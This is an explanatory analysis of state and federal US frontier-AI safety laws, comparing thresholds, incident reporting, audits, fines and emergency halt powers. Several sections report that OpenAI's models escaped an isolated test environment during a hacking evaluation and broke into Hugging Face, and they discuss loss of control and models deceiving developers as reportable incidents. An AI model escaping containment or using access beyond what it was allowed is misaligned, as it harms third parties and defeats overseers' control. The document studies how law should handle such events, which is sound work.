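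The maximum fine of $1 million is a tenth of the earlier maximum for repeat offenders, but a hundred times the earlier maximum for an innocent late filing. The trade groups complained that it was excessive for a possible paperwork error and asked for at least 60 days to correct mistakes. But $1 million is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for the smallest company that can be fined that much, and 0.005 per cent for a company earning $20 billion. The EU's maximum for the larger company would be 3 per cent. Since the fine is per violation, the total could be higher, but the law does not specify how to count violations. Releasing a model without a promised test might count as one violation, or as one for every day that the model stays available.

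### The Hugging Face hack and the first year

The first well-known case for the incident clause came in July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke out of a supposedly isolated environment during a test of their hacking abilities and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The state concluded that the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026).

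No one was killed or injured, which rules out the clauses on stolen weights and loss of control, and the damage was far below $1 billion. The clause on deception comes closest to applying, but it requires evidence of a materially higher catastrophic risk. The result would probably have been different under the July 2025 text, which counted loss of control if it damaged property, including intangible property. A break-in at another company's servers arguably does that.

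Pho reports that Wiener thought Newsom should have accepted SB 1047 instead. That bill would have come closer to covering the hack, because its list of incidents included a model acting on its own without a user's request, even if nobody was hurt. But the event still had to demonstrably increase the risk of a critical harm, so OpenAI's lawyers could have disputed whether the hack qualified.

California then sued OpenAI under other laws. On 16 November 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta alleged that the company had created a public nuisance and broken the state's Unfair Competition Law, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. Bonta called the hack one of 80 known incidents. OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out over a problem every major laboratory has identified. Neither this account nor the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered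 the public* (2026) mentions a claim under SB 53.

One likely reason is that SB 53 offers only a fine, whereas Bonta wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up profits from the conduct, as the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports. He could bring the case because SB 53 does not displace other state laws. The case suggests that SB 53 has not yet given the state much of the information it was meant to produce. Bonta argues in his complaint that nobody knows the full extent of the violations because OpenAI has not been transparent, and his office said the company had not answered detailed questions.

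Little public information is available about other companies' compliance. The Office of Emergency Services must begin reporting on critical safety incidents, with the companies' names removed, from 1 January 2027. Individual incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law.

### Proposals to change the law

OpenAI called for a stricter SB 53 in August 2026, a month after the Hugging Face hack. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that the company wanted the law to require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could get past another company's security and expose confidential information. This would be the first safety check that SB 53 itself prescribes, and a company could not weaken it by rewriting its framework. The requirement would also cover the Hugging Face hack, because it is defined by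 dangerous conduct rather than by casualties.

Newsom went further on 18 November, when he released recommendations from an expert group he had convened by executive order in September. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* attributes the report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, to the state's Government Operations Agency. The report proposes mandatory state standards for safety, security and transparency. Licensed independent organisations would turn the standards into tests and give the state their unredacted findings. Officials could order a developer to halt a model if there was compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control of the model, and the developer could challenge the order in court.

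If the legislature adopted the standards, developers could no longer decide what their testing duty contains. Alder and Birch would face the same minimum, and an outsider would check both. The plan would also reverse several of the September 2025 amendments. According to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, the plan would extend whistleblower protection to contractors and former employees, widen the list of reportable incidents and cut the reporting deadline from 15 days to 48 hours. Widening the list matters more than shortening the deadline, because a 48-hour limit on the current list would still not have required a report on the Hugging Face incident.

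Auditors are less independent when the companies they audit pay them. A staff member at the auditing non-profit METR told a state Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the laboratories, according to CalMatters. The report suggests that the state consider assigning auditors itself.

The proposals give much less detail about who would be covered. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), which carries the Governor's announcement, refers to baseline standards for "all AI companies", while UA.News describes duties for major developers of advanced models. Neither gives a new compute or revenue figure. Whether small companies are covered would matter a great deal, because a compulsory independent test costs them far more than a half-page transparency report does.

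Advice on that question should come from the Department of Technology, which must send the legislature its first recommendations on the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" by 1 January 2027. It has to consider whether companies can tell before training if the law will cover them, whether the test is simple and whether outsiders can verify it. It must also follow any federal definition that fits the law's purposes. Its mandate does not cover the definitions of catastrophic risk and critical safety incident, which kept the Hugging Face hack outside the law. Newsom's successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on legislation after he takes office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Leaders Back Newsom's AI Safety Framework as Becerra Vows Action in January* (2026).

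## New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315

New York and Illinois use the same scope test as California, with thresholds of 10^26 FLOP and $500 million. New York's legislature passed a bill with its own test in June 2025, three months before California enacted SB 53, but Governor Kathy Hochul then insisted on replacing most of the bill with California's text. Illinois started from California's text in 2026 and added a requirement for an outside audit.

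### The bill that New York passed in June 2025

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), known as the RAISE Act, was closer to the vetoed SB 1047 than to SB 53. Its sponsors were state senator Andrew Gounardes and Assembly member Alex Bores. A frontier model had to meet both of SB 1047's tests, more than 10^26 FLOP and more than $100 million of compute at market prices, and only the final training run counted towards the cost. The duties applied to a "large developer", which had trained at least one such model and spent more than $100 million in total on compute for training frontier models. Revenue didn't matter, so a large developer funded by investors had the same duties as Google. The bill had no update clause.

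Before deploying a frontier model, a large developer had to write a safety and security protocol, publish it with redactions, and keep test records detailed enough for others to repeat the tests. "Deploying" included most internal use, apart from developing and evaluating models. The bill also prohibited deploying a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It defined critical harm as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion of damage, from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon or from serious criminal conduct by a model acting with no meaningful human intervention.

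SB 1047 listed factors for judging whether a developer took reasonable care, but the RAISE Act gave no guidance on which risks were unreasonable. Hochul later complained in a memorandum that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity" (quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). That seems a fair criticism of the release ban.

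The maximum fine was $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for each later one. The Attorney General could also have asked a court for an order, such as one to stop a release.

### The clause on distilled models

The bill also counted a distilled model as a frontier model if its developer made it from a model above the main thresholds and spent more than $5 million on compute to do so. The New York State Senate's earlier version had no $5 million minimum, so it would have covered any small model distilled from a frontier model.

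The clause covered fewer companies than it seems to. Suppose Alder, the company from the Lakeland example, spends $300 million on a large model and $8 million on distilling a small one from it. Alder is a large developer, so it needs a protocol for the small model too. Cedar, a start-up, distils Alder's large model for the same $8 million. Cedar has trained a frontier model, but it has no duties because it has spent less than the $100 million that makes a company a large developer. It would have to build 13 such models before the bill covered it.

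The clause would therefore have covered leading laboratories' cheaper versions of their own models, but not copies made by a low-budget competitor. A developer could also have argued that a noticeably weaker copy did not count, because the definition required "similar or equivalent capabilities". Even so, the clause addressed a gap in both SB 53 and the EU's compute threshold.

### The governor's rewrite

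A New York governor can hold a bill until the end of the year and sign it on condition that the legislature later passes agreed changes, called chapter amendments. Hochul did this with the RAISE Act in December 2025. According to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025), her draft replaced the original act with text nearly identical to SB 53.

City & State's *Hochul and legislative leaders play game of chicken with AI regulations* (2025) reported that legislators received the draft as a take-it-or-leave-it offer. The draft replaced the cost test with the revenue test and removed the ban on unsafe releases. The American Prospect reported that it also cut the fines to a flat $1 million. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reported that the sponsors won back a requirement that companies report incidents within 72 hours instead of 15 days,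 and a new state office to oversee the law. The final text also allows $3 million fines for repeat violations.

Hochul signed the act on 19 December 2025 and the amendments on 27 March 2026. The amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027. The original text was due to take effect on 19 March, 90 days after she signed it, so it appears to have been nominally in force for eight days. The table compares the original text with the amended version, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*.

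| | Passed in June 2025 | Final law |
|---|---|---|
| Who has the full duties | Companies that have spent more than $100 million on compute for frontier models | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million, counting affiliates |
| Duties of other developers above 10^26 FLOP | None | The lower tier, as in California |
| Distilled models | Covered above $5 million of compute, if the company is a large developer | Covered only above 10^26 FLOP |
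| Releasing a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Prohibited | No prohibition |
| Deaths or serious injuries in the definition of harm | At least 100 | More than 50 |
| Theft of model weights | Reportable if it shows an increased risk of critical harm | Reportable if someone dies or is injured |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

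### Which companies moved in or out

The leading American laboratories meet both the old and new tests for coverage. The change matters most for companies that spend heavily on compute but have little revenue. A start-up that spent $150 million training a model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP and has $40 million in annual revenue would have been subject to every duty in the June bill. It is now subject only to the lower tier's duties and faces no fines under the act.

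The revenue test only partly excludes Chinese developers, although City & State also expected it to exclude them because they tend to earn less. A Chinese laboratory that trains a model with more than 10^26 FLOP still has the lower tier's duties if the model is available in New York. If the laboratory also belongs to a large technology group, it has the full duties, because its affiliates' revenue counts.

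The final law also covers some companies that the June bill did not. Suppose a company with $3 billion in revenue trains a model with 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP at a compute cost of $60 million. The company had no duties under the June bill, because the model cost less than $100 million, but it has all the duties under the final law. The new test will cover more such companies as compute gets cheaper. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* describes the old threshold as covering a different, and potentially broader, set of companies. That threshold covered more well-funded start-ups but fewer high-revenue companies that train models cheaply.

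The final law is also limited to general-purpose models, unlike the June bill. The June bill would have covered a specialised biology model above both of its thresholds, but the final law excludes it.

### New York's 72 hours and its new office

New York kept the 72-hour deadline but accepted California's narrower list of incidents. The San Francisco Public Press argues that this turned an early-warning system into a record of disasters that have already happened. That overstates the change a little, because the clause on models that deceive their developers can apply before anyone is hurt. The newspaper is right about stolen weights, though. Gounardes' office said the sponsors had closed a loophole by making theft reportable even when no one was injured, but the December deal reopened it.

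The June bill's list of reportable incidents included a model acting without a user's request and the critical failure of a developer's controls, if the event was demonstrable evidence of a higher risk of critical harm. OpenAI might well have had to report the Hugging Face hack under that bill. Under the final definition, which matches California's, a similar hack in 2027 would probably not be reportable in New York, and the 72-hour deadline would therefore probably not apply.

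The new office inside the Department of Financial Services could plausibly extend reporting to weight thefts that injure nobody, because it can write rules to implement the law and may consider additional reporting requirements. California's Office of Emergency Services has no such general power. The New York office probably cannot change the 10^26 or $500 million thresholds, because they are in the statute's definitions, so changing which developers the law covers would take a new law.

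Large developers must also file a statement with the office, naming their owners and contacts, before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. They must also pay a share of the office's costs. Failing to file can cost a developer $1,000 a day.

New York also requires a framework to describe "in detail" how the company "handles" each of the ten subjects that California lists, while SB 53 requires only a description of how the company "approaches" them. Justine Gluck, in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*, thinks the different verb may matter little in practice. The words "in detail" seem more useful, since the Attorney General could cite them to object to a framework like Birch's, which promised to assess biological risk only "where appropriate".

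Unlike California's law, the RAISE Act has no whistleblower protections. It also applies only to models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York. The Future of Privacy Forum suggests this limit could help the act survive a claim that it unconstitutionally burdens trade between states.

### Illinois adds a yearly audit

Illinois legislators passed SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, by 52 votes to 5 in the Senate and 110 to 0 in the House. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026, making Illinois the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The act copies California's scope test, its definition of catastrophic risk and its list of critical safety incidents. It takes New York's 72-hour reporting deadline and its fines of up to $1 million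 for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. As in California and New York, only large developers can be fined.

Each year a large developer must hire an outside auditor with technical expertise in the safety of frontier models. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor gets access to all the material it reasonably needs, including unredacted documents, but the developer can require it to work on site and forbid copying or note-taking. The report must state whether the developer has substantially complied, describe and explain any material deviations, assess internal controls, and disclose the auditor's methods and conflicts of interest.

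Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency also get a redacted copy. If they request the report, they are entitled only to a version with the redactions the act permits, so the auditor sees more than the state does.

The audit covers the act's section on frameworks, transparency reports, summaries of internal risk and misleading statements. It doesn't directly cover the separate section on incident reports, so an auditor has no explicit duty to check whether a company reported every incident on time. But the framework must explain how the company identifies and responds to incidents, so the auditor can still examine some of its incident handling.

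A bigger limit is that the auditor judges the company against its own framework. Alder promised that outside biologists would test every model, so its auditor can find out whether they did. Birch promised a test "where appropriate", which leaves its auditor almost nothing to check. The audits that California dropped in 2025 would also have checked whether a company's protocol was clear enough to judge compliance, but Illinois did not include that check.

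*Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, supports the law but raises the same problem, noting that several laboratories publish commitments too vague to audit. The requirement could even make this worse, because a company that makes precise promises is now more likely to face a public finding against it. The Center also wants states to set substantive standards for frameworks.

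It also states that New York had passed a similar audit requirement and then dropped it. The June 2025 text contains no audit clause, so if the bill ever had one, the sponsors removed it before the legislature voted.

### Why Illinois starts in two stages

The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the duties to have a framework and to hire an auditor begin a year later. Large developers must file their ownership statement and pay fees from 2027. Incident reports and whistleblower protections have no date of their own, so they also start in 2027. For the same reason, transparency reports and quarterly summaries of internal risk formally start then too. However, a large developer's transparency report must summarise assessments made under its framework, which Illinois does not require until 2028. Most large developers will already have a framework because of California's law.

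In May 2026 the Senate moved the main date from 2027 to 2028, in amendments that drew on requests from Anthropic, the non-profit Secure AI, the emergency management agency and Senate Republicans (Schweikert, 2026, *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances*). Opponents had argued that nobody was ready to do the audits, and the extra year gives auditors time to develop methods and companies time to write frameworks that an outsider can check. The duties that start in 2027 need much less preparation, since a company can file a form or report an incident without an auditor. The state should also learn from the early filings which companies it will have to supervise, and the fees will pay for that supervision.

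The audit duty begins on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later. A frontier developer that earns $400 million in 2027 and $3 billion in 2028 becomes large on 1 January 2029 and must hire auditors from 1 April. A company with $30 billion in revenue that begins its first training run above 10^26 FLOP on 1 June 2028 becomes large that day, and its audit duty starts on 30 August.

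The 90 days apply only to the audit. Both companies need a framework and a filed statement as soon as they qualify, although they can usually predict that date from their own revenue and training plans. The act sets no deadline for finishing an audit. It requires a company to hire an auditor annually and to publish within 30 days of receiving the report, so the first reports may not appear until late 2028 or later.

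### The three state laws side by side

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act as amended | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits 1 January 2028 |
| Report of a critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the company determines, or has facts supporting a reasonable belief, that it occurred | 72 hours after the company has facts supporting a reasonable belief that it occurred |
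| Report if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Publication of a material change to the framework | 30 days | 30 days | 30 days |
| Summary of risk from internal use | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule | Every three months, or an agreed schedule | Every three months, or an agreed schedule |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year; report public within 30 days of receipt |
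| Ownership statement | None | Every two years | Every year |
| Maximum fine, large developers only | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per violation |
| Fine for not filing the ownership statement | None | $1,000 a day | $1,000 a day |

A developer covered by all three laws can mostly meet them with one set of documents if it follows the strictest version of each term. In 2028 Alder, with a 3 × 10^26 FLOP model and $2 billion in revenue, needs a framework that covers the ten subjects in enough detail for New York. It also needs a transparency report for each new or substantially modified frontier model, with risk summaries in a machine-readable format for Illinois. Alder must also send quarterly summaries of internal risk to three state bodies, file ownership statements in New York and Illinois, and hire an auditor.

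New York and Illinois effectively set Alder's deadline for reporting incidents in California too. If its engineers learn at 9 a.m. on Monday 6 March 2028 that a critical safety incident has probably occurred, Alder must tell New York's office, Illinois's agency and the Illinois Attorney General by 9 a.m. on Thursday. California allows until 21 March, but Alder gains little by waiting once the other two states know. All three states have the same 24-hour rule for immediate danger.

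The fines add up across states because all three laws require a company to follow its own framework. If Alder skips a test it promised, it breaks all three laws and could owe up to $3 million. A second breach could cost $7 million ($1 million in California and $3 million in each of the other two states), which is only 0.35 per cent of its yearly revenue. Alder must also publish its Illinois audit report, so the Attorneys General of New York and California can read about a skipped test and bring their own cases. California therefore gets some of the benefit of the audit requirement it removed from its own bill.

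### Supporters and critics

OpenAI and Anthropic both supported SB 315, after backing different Illinois bills in the spring. Fortune (2026) reported in April that OpenAI supported a bill that would have limited developers' liability for catastrophes, while Anthropic preferred one requiring public safety and child protection plans. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, published in July, OpenAI's Chris Lehane (2026) welcomed the three state laws as a step towards a common baseline. Under this approach, which OpenAI calls "reverse federalism", states align their rules first and the federal government then builds a national standard.

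Hochul had a similar aim, and so did Tech:NYC, a New York industry group that lobbied for California's text. Bores wanted California's law to be a minimum that other states could exceed. After the signing he argued that New York had proved SB 53 was "not the ceiling". Gounardes was less satisfied and said in January that he might try to restore the sponsors' approach.

Most of the opposition in Illinois was about the audit. NetChoice's *Illinois SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act VETO REQUEST* (2026) asked Pritzker to veto the bill or strike only the audit clause. NetChoice argued that the auditing standards, certifying bodies and methods the law relies on do not exist. CCIA's *SB 315- Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (Veto Request)* (2026), from another technology trade association, also focused on the audit's practical problems. TechNet, a network of technology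 executives, objected that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards.

Daniel Didech, the House sponsor, replied that small specialist firms and the large international accounting firms could do the work (Schweikert, 2026, *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*). The audit is less demanding than the trade groups suggest, because it checks whether a company kept its own promises, not whether its model is safe. But the act requires "generally accepted auditing standards", which do not yet exist for frontier AI safety, and it has no exception for a company that cannot find a qualified auditor by 2028.

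Jeremy Kudon of the American Innovators Network, a coalition of start-ups and small AI companies, called the audits an "expensive requirement" for firms with few or no lawyers. Firms that small are unlikely to need an audit, since the requirement applies only to companies with at least $500 million in revenue. More persuasively, he expects that figure to look small as AI companies grow, and the act has no way to raise it without new legislation. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* cites a projection that about 30 models will exceed 10^26 FLOP by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. If the revenue and compute thresholds stay the same, the law will gradually cover companies well behind the frontier.

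Jonathan Iwry, a fellow at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton Accountable AI Lab, worries that the states will lock in modest standards for the long term. The shared template seems to be spreading. IAPP, a privacy professionals' association, reports that Connecticut's SB 5 contains requirements for frontier models with similar coverage thresholds. New York's office must recommend any changes to its law every year from January 2028, and Illinois's agency must do the same from January 2029.

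## The FRONTIER Act in the US Congress

Congress could replace much of the California, New York and Illinois laws with one federal law. On 23 July 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced H.R. 9925, the FRONTIER Act, in the House, with two co-sponsors from each party. The bill keeps the states' compute threshold and their figures for deaths and damage, but it sorts companies by a different test. It also has an outside verifier judge whether the largest companies' safeguards are adequate, and lets the government halt a model. At the start of December the House had not voted on the bill, and Trahan was rewriting it.

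### Three tiers above 10^26 FLOP

Under the US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a company becomes a frontier developer when it starts to train a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 FLOP, whatever its revenue. It moves up a tier if it meets both a revenue test and a spending test, which cover the preceding 36 months and include affiliates. Companies in each tier also have the duties of the tiers below it.

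| Tier | Revenue over 36 months | AI spending over 36 months | Duties added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No test | No test | Publish a report with each new or substantially modified model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, or to the police within 24 if lives are in immediate danger |
| Large frontier developer | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire a compliance auditor every year; send a summary of risks from internal use every three months; register every year and pay a fee |
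| Very large frontier developer | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Retain a licensed verifier, who reports at least every six months on whether the company's risk mitigation is adequate |

AI spending means everything a company pays to develop, train, modify, secure and evaluate AI, regardless of how it accounts for the cost. The large tier begins at three-year averages of about $17 million in revenue and $333 million in AI spending a year, so whether an AI laboratory qualifies will usually depend on its spending. The top tier begins at averages of about $1.7 billion in revenue and $3.3 billion in AI spending a year.

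Companies must redo the calculation on the first day of every month. Alder, the company from the Lakeland example, earns $2 billion a year. If it spends $250 million a month on AI, its 36-month totals are $6 billion of revenue and $9 billion of spending, so it is a large developer. If it then raises this spending to $350 million a month, the total grows by $100 million each month and Alder moves into the very large tier after ten months. Under a one-year test at the same average rate, it would move up after four. The long window stops one unusual year from changing a company's tier, but it also delays the change for a company that is growing fast.

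Security and evaluation costs count as AI spending, so a company that hires more safety testers moves closer to the next tier. The effect is small, and excluding them would tempt companies to relabel ordinary engineering as evaluation.

### Incidents, frameworks and daily fines

The bill's list of critical safety incidents is wider than the states'. Theft of a frontier model's weights and loss of control both count, even if nobody is hurt. California concluded that it could not require a report of the Hugging Face hack. Under the FRONTIER Act, OpenAI would probably have had 72 hours to report it, because its models had left the environment meant to contain them. OpenAI could still have disputed that this was a "loss of control", since the bill does not define the term. Kelley (2026), in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*, reported that Suhas Subramanyam, a Democratic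 co-sponsor, wanted to add language on containment after the hack.

A large developer's framework has to cover nine subjects, most of them familiar from the state laws. The important difference is that a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would set minimum requirements for frameworks, so developers would no longer decide alone how demanding theirs are. The Under Secretary would have to set the requirements within 180 days of enactment and review them every year. Birch's promise to test "where appropriate" would break the law if the requirements made every framework name its tests for biological risk. Requirements as general as the statute would change little.

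The main fine is up to $1 million per violation, and each day that a violation continues counts as a separate violation. The state laws do not count days separately for their main fines. If Alder published its framework 60 days late, it could owe up to $60 million, or 3 per cent of its yearly revenue, compared with at most $1 million for one violation in California. The fine for failing to register is $10,000 a day, ten times that in New York and Illinois. The US Attorney General can enforce the fines, and so can any state Attorney General who opts in to receive the federal reports.

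The federal fines, unlike the state ones, also apply to the lowest tier. A start-up that earns $40 million a year and publishes a release report 40 days late could in theory owe a full year's revenue. A court would probably set a much lower fine, but the bill does not require it to.

### Compliance audits and adequacy assessments

The yearly compliance audit closely resembles the one in Illinois. An outside auditor, who needs no licence, checks whether a large developer has followed its own framework. Very large developers must also hire an independent verification organisation, a private body licensed by the Under Secretary, to assess whether their framework and safeguards are adequate.

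Suppose Birch has grown into the top tier. It tests one in five of its models to see whether they help users with pathogens, and records its reason for each test it skips. The auditor can truthfully report that Birch complied with its framework, but the verifier has to consider whether skipping those tests left the danger too high, and can report that it did.

The verifier's standard is "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". A company meets it when the expected benefits of its model outweigh the catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. Suppose a model should bring $50 billion of benefits and has a 1 per cent chance of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected loss is $10 billion, so the model passes. It would pass even if the developer refused to install a $5 million safeguard that could cut that chance to 0.1 per cent, because the standard covers only total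 benefits and total risk, not whether the company could cheaply reduce the risk. A court applying SB 1047's standard of reasonable care would probably have considered the safeguard. The federal standard also allows more risk from a more useful model, and verifiers would have to estimate benefits, which safety expertise does little to prepare them for.

The verifier sends each report to both the developer and the Under Secretary. The developer has 14 days to describe how it will respond, and the verifier has seven more to give an opinion on that response. The developer must send the response and the opinion to the Under Secretary within 30 days of receiving the report. It must also publish a redacted copy. But no clause directly requires the developer to make the recommended changes or imposes a fine for inadequate mitigation. The Under Secretary's rules must cover "circumstances mandating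 corrective action", so officials could add that duty. Until they did, a bad assessment would put pressure on the developer mainly through publicity. If the verifier found an imminent catastrophic risk, however, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce.

Verifiers would lose their licence if models they approved turned out to fall short, unless they had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy. Victims of a catastrophe could sue a verifier only for wilful misconduct that caused death or serious injury, proven by clear and convincing evidence. Verifiers' incentive to be strict would therefore come almost entirely from the Under Secretary. That incentive has to be strong, because each verifier would depend on a few very large clients. The bill requires rules on conflicts of interest and a yearly report to Congress by its auditing agency, the Government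 Accountability Office, on whether verifiers are independent.

To allow for the shortage of verifiers, the top tier's duty begins a year after the Under Secretary first licenses one with spare capacity. If the law took effect on 1 March 2027, the licensing rules would be due by 28 August 2027, and the first frameworks and compliance auditors by 1 March 2028. If the first such licence were granted on 1 June 2028, the top tier's duty would start on 1 June 2029. This avoids the problem that trade groups raised in Illinois, where the audit duty has a fixed date whether or not auditors exist. But if the Under Secretary never licensed a verifier, very large developers would never owe the duty that sets them apart.

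### Emergency orders

The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The Secretary could issue a provisional order after only a preliminary determination. The company would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but the Secretary could skip both by explaining in writing that the danger is too imminent to wait.

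A provisional order lasts at most 45 days. The company has ten days to request a hearing, and the Secretary then has 30 days to hold it and decide. If both use all their time, the Secretary has five days left to make a full written finding and issue a final order. Final orders last 90 days, and the Secretary can renew them with a new finding each time. Courts cannot review a provisional order until the Secretary issues a final one, except on constitutional grounds. The penalty for violating an order is up to $10 million a day, and anyone who does so wilfully faces up to ten years in prison.

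An order also applies to modified versions of the halted model and to later models trained largely on its outputs. The rule on outputs is the bill's only provision on distillation. An order binds the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act together with them, so it would not stop unrelated people who had already downloaded an open-weight model.

The trigger is loosely defined. An "imminent catastrophic risk" is a "present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk of the listed harms. Read literally, this definition covers a model that might cause a disaster in five years, because the risk is already present. A court would probably give "imminent" its ordinary meaning, but the definition should turn on how soon the harm could occur rather than whether the risk already exists.

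These orders would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model on the grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. This limit looks like a response to the letter that led Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5 six weeks before the bill appeared. But the letter's stated reason was the danger that foreign military intelligence would use the models. Officials could cite the same reason again and argue that the limit did not apply because they were not acting on a catastrophic risk.

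The Secretary's power to halt a model also depends on the compute threshold, because it covers only frontier models. If the threshold rose to 10^27 FLOP, the Secretary could no longer halt a model trained with 5 × 10^26 FLOP, even one already on the market.

### How the June draft differed

Obernolte and Trahan had published an earlier version, the US House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), on 4 June. Its 269 pages also covered workforce programmes, research and cybersecurity. Saxena (2026) explains in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that the sponsors split it up because a single bill would have gone to as many as eight House committees. Most of the package cleared the Science Committee in July, while the safety provisions became the FRONTIER Act and went to the Energy and Commerce Committee.

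| | June draft | July bill |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest tier | Above 10^26 FLOP, with revenue over $50 million | Above 10^26 FLOP |
| Framework and audit | Revenue over $500 million | Revenue over $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion |
| Period for the money tests | Previous calendar year | Preceding 36 months |
| Outside review | One licensed verifier checks compliance and adequacy twice a year for every large developer | An auditor checks compliance yearly; a licensed verifier checks adequacy for very large developers only |
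| Incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Failure of a model's safeguards | Reportable | Not reportable in itself |
| Emergency orders | None | Secretary of Commerce |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | None |
| Changes to the thresholds | Congress, after yearly advice | The Under Secretary may raise them |
| End date for the safety duties | Three years after enactment | None |

The July bill covers more small companies than the June draft, but places lighter duties on some companies with high revenue. A start-up with a model trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP and $40 million in yearly revenue had no duties under the June draft but has the lowest tier's duties under the July bill. A company that earns $3 billion a year, but has spent only $400 million on AI in three years, drops from the full June duties to the lowest tier. Alder, which has spent $9 billion on AI, must still have a compliance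 audit but no longer needs anyone to judge whether its safeguards are adequate.

The sponsors have said little about why they changed the tests. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026), Scott Franklin, a Republican co-sponsor, said that tying coverage to AI research and development spending would spare smaller innovators needless federal paperwork. Scott Peters, a Democrat, credited researchers, experts and civil society groups with improving the bill, but neither he nor Franklin explained the figures.

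Franklin's reason explains only the spending test, which keeps companies from other industries that are just experimenting with AI out of the upper tiers. Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposed threshold would do the same, but at $1 billion in one year, it was three times the bill's rate. Franklin also said the bill focuses only on "the handful of companies" developing the most powerful models, not on start-ups. That fits the top tier, but in the lowest tier the sponsors removed the revenue condition that had exempted start-ups in June.

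The bill probably splits the outside review in two to reduce the number of licensed verifiers the country needs at the start. Under the June draft, every company with more than $500 million in revenue needed a licensed verifier within a year, when none existed. The split gives ordinary auditors the easier task and reserves verifiers for the companies that spend most. It also leaves companies like Alder and Birch without an outside judgment of whether their promises are sufficient.

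### Four drafting collisions

Several of the bill's parameters conflict with each other, most seriously in the update clause. The Under Secretary "shall" set each threshold at the level that best covers the models and developers that present catastrophic risk and leaves out the rest. The factors to consider include cheaper hardware and inflation, which favor raising the figures, and better algorithms, which favor lowering the compute figure. But the clause lets the Under Secretary only "increase" the thresholds. Suppose that by 2029 a model trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP can guide a novice through making a pathogen. Under the criteria, the compute threshold should fall, but the Under Secretary could not lower it.

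The Under Secretary can raise the threshold if it covers too many companies but cannot lower it if it covers too few. The review every two years also considers only whether an increase is warranted. An increase might be permanent, since the bill does not mention returning to an earlier figure. Replacing "increase" with "adjust" would let the Under Secretary also lower the threshold when the criteria support it. Companies just below the threshold would lose some certainty, but the bill already delays any change by at least 180 days after publication.

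The bill uses the term "substantial modification" for two purposes that need different definitions. It defines the term as a significant change in how a company deploys a model, such as releasing the weights or adding a feature, that makes a new risk assessment necessary. That definition suits the release report, because the public should hear about a new way of using a model. But the term also determines which compute counts towards the 10^26 FLOP threshold, since the total includes the original training run and any later "fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other substantial modification". The definition suits this purpose poorly, because releasing weights takes almost no compute and training that takes a great deal may not change how the model is deployed.

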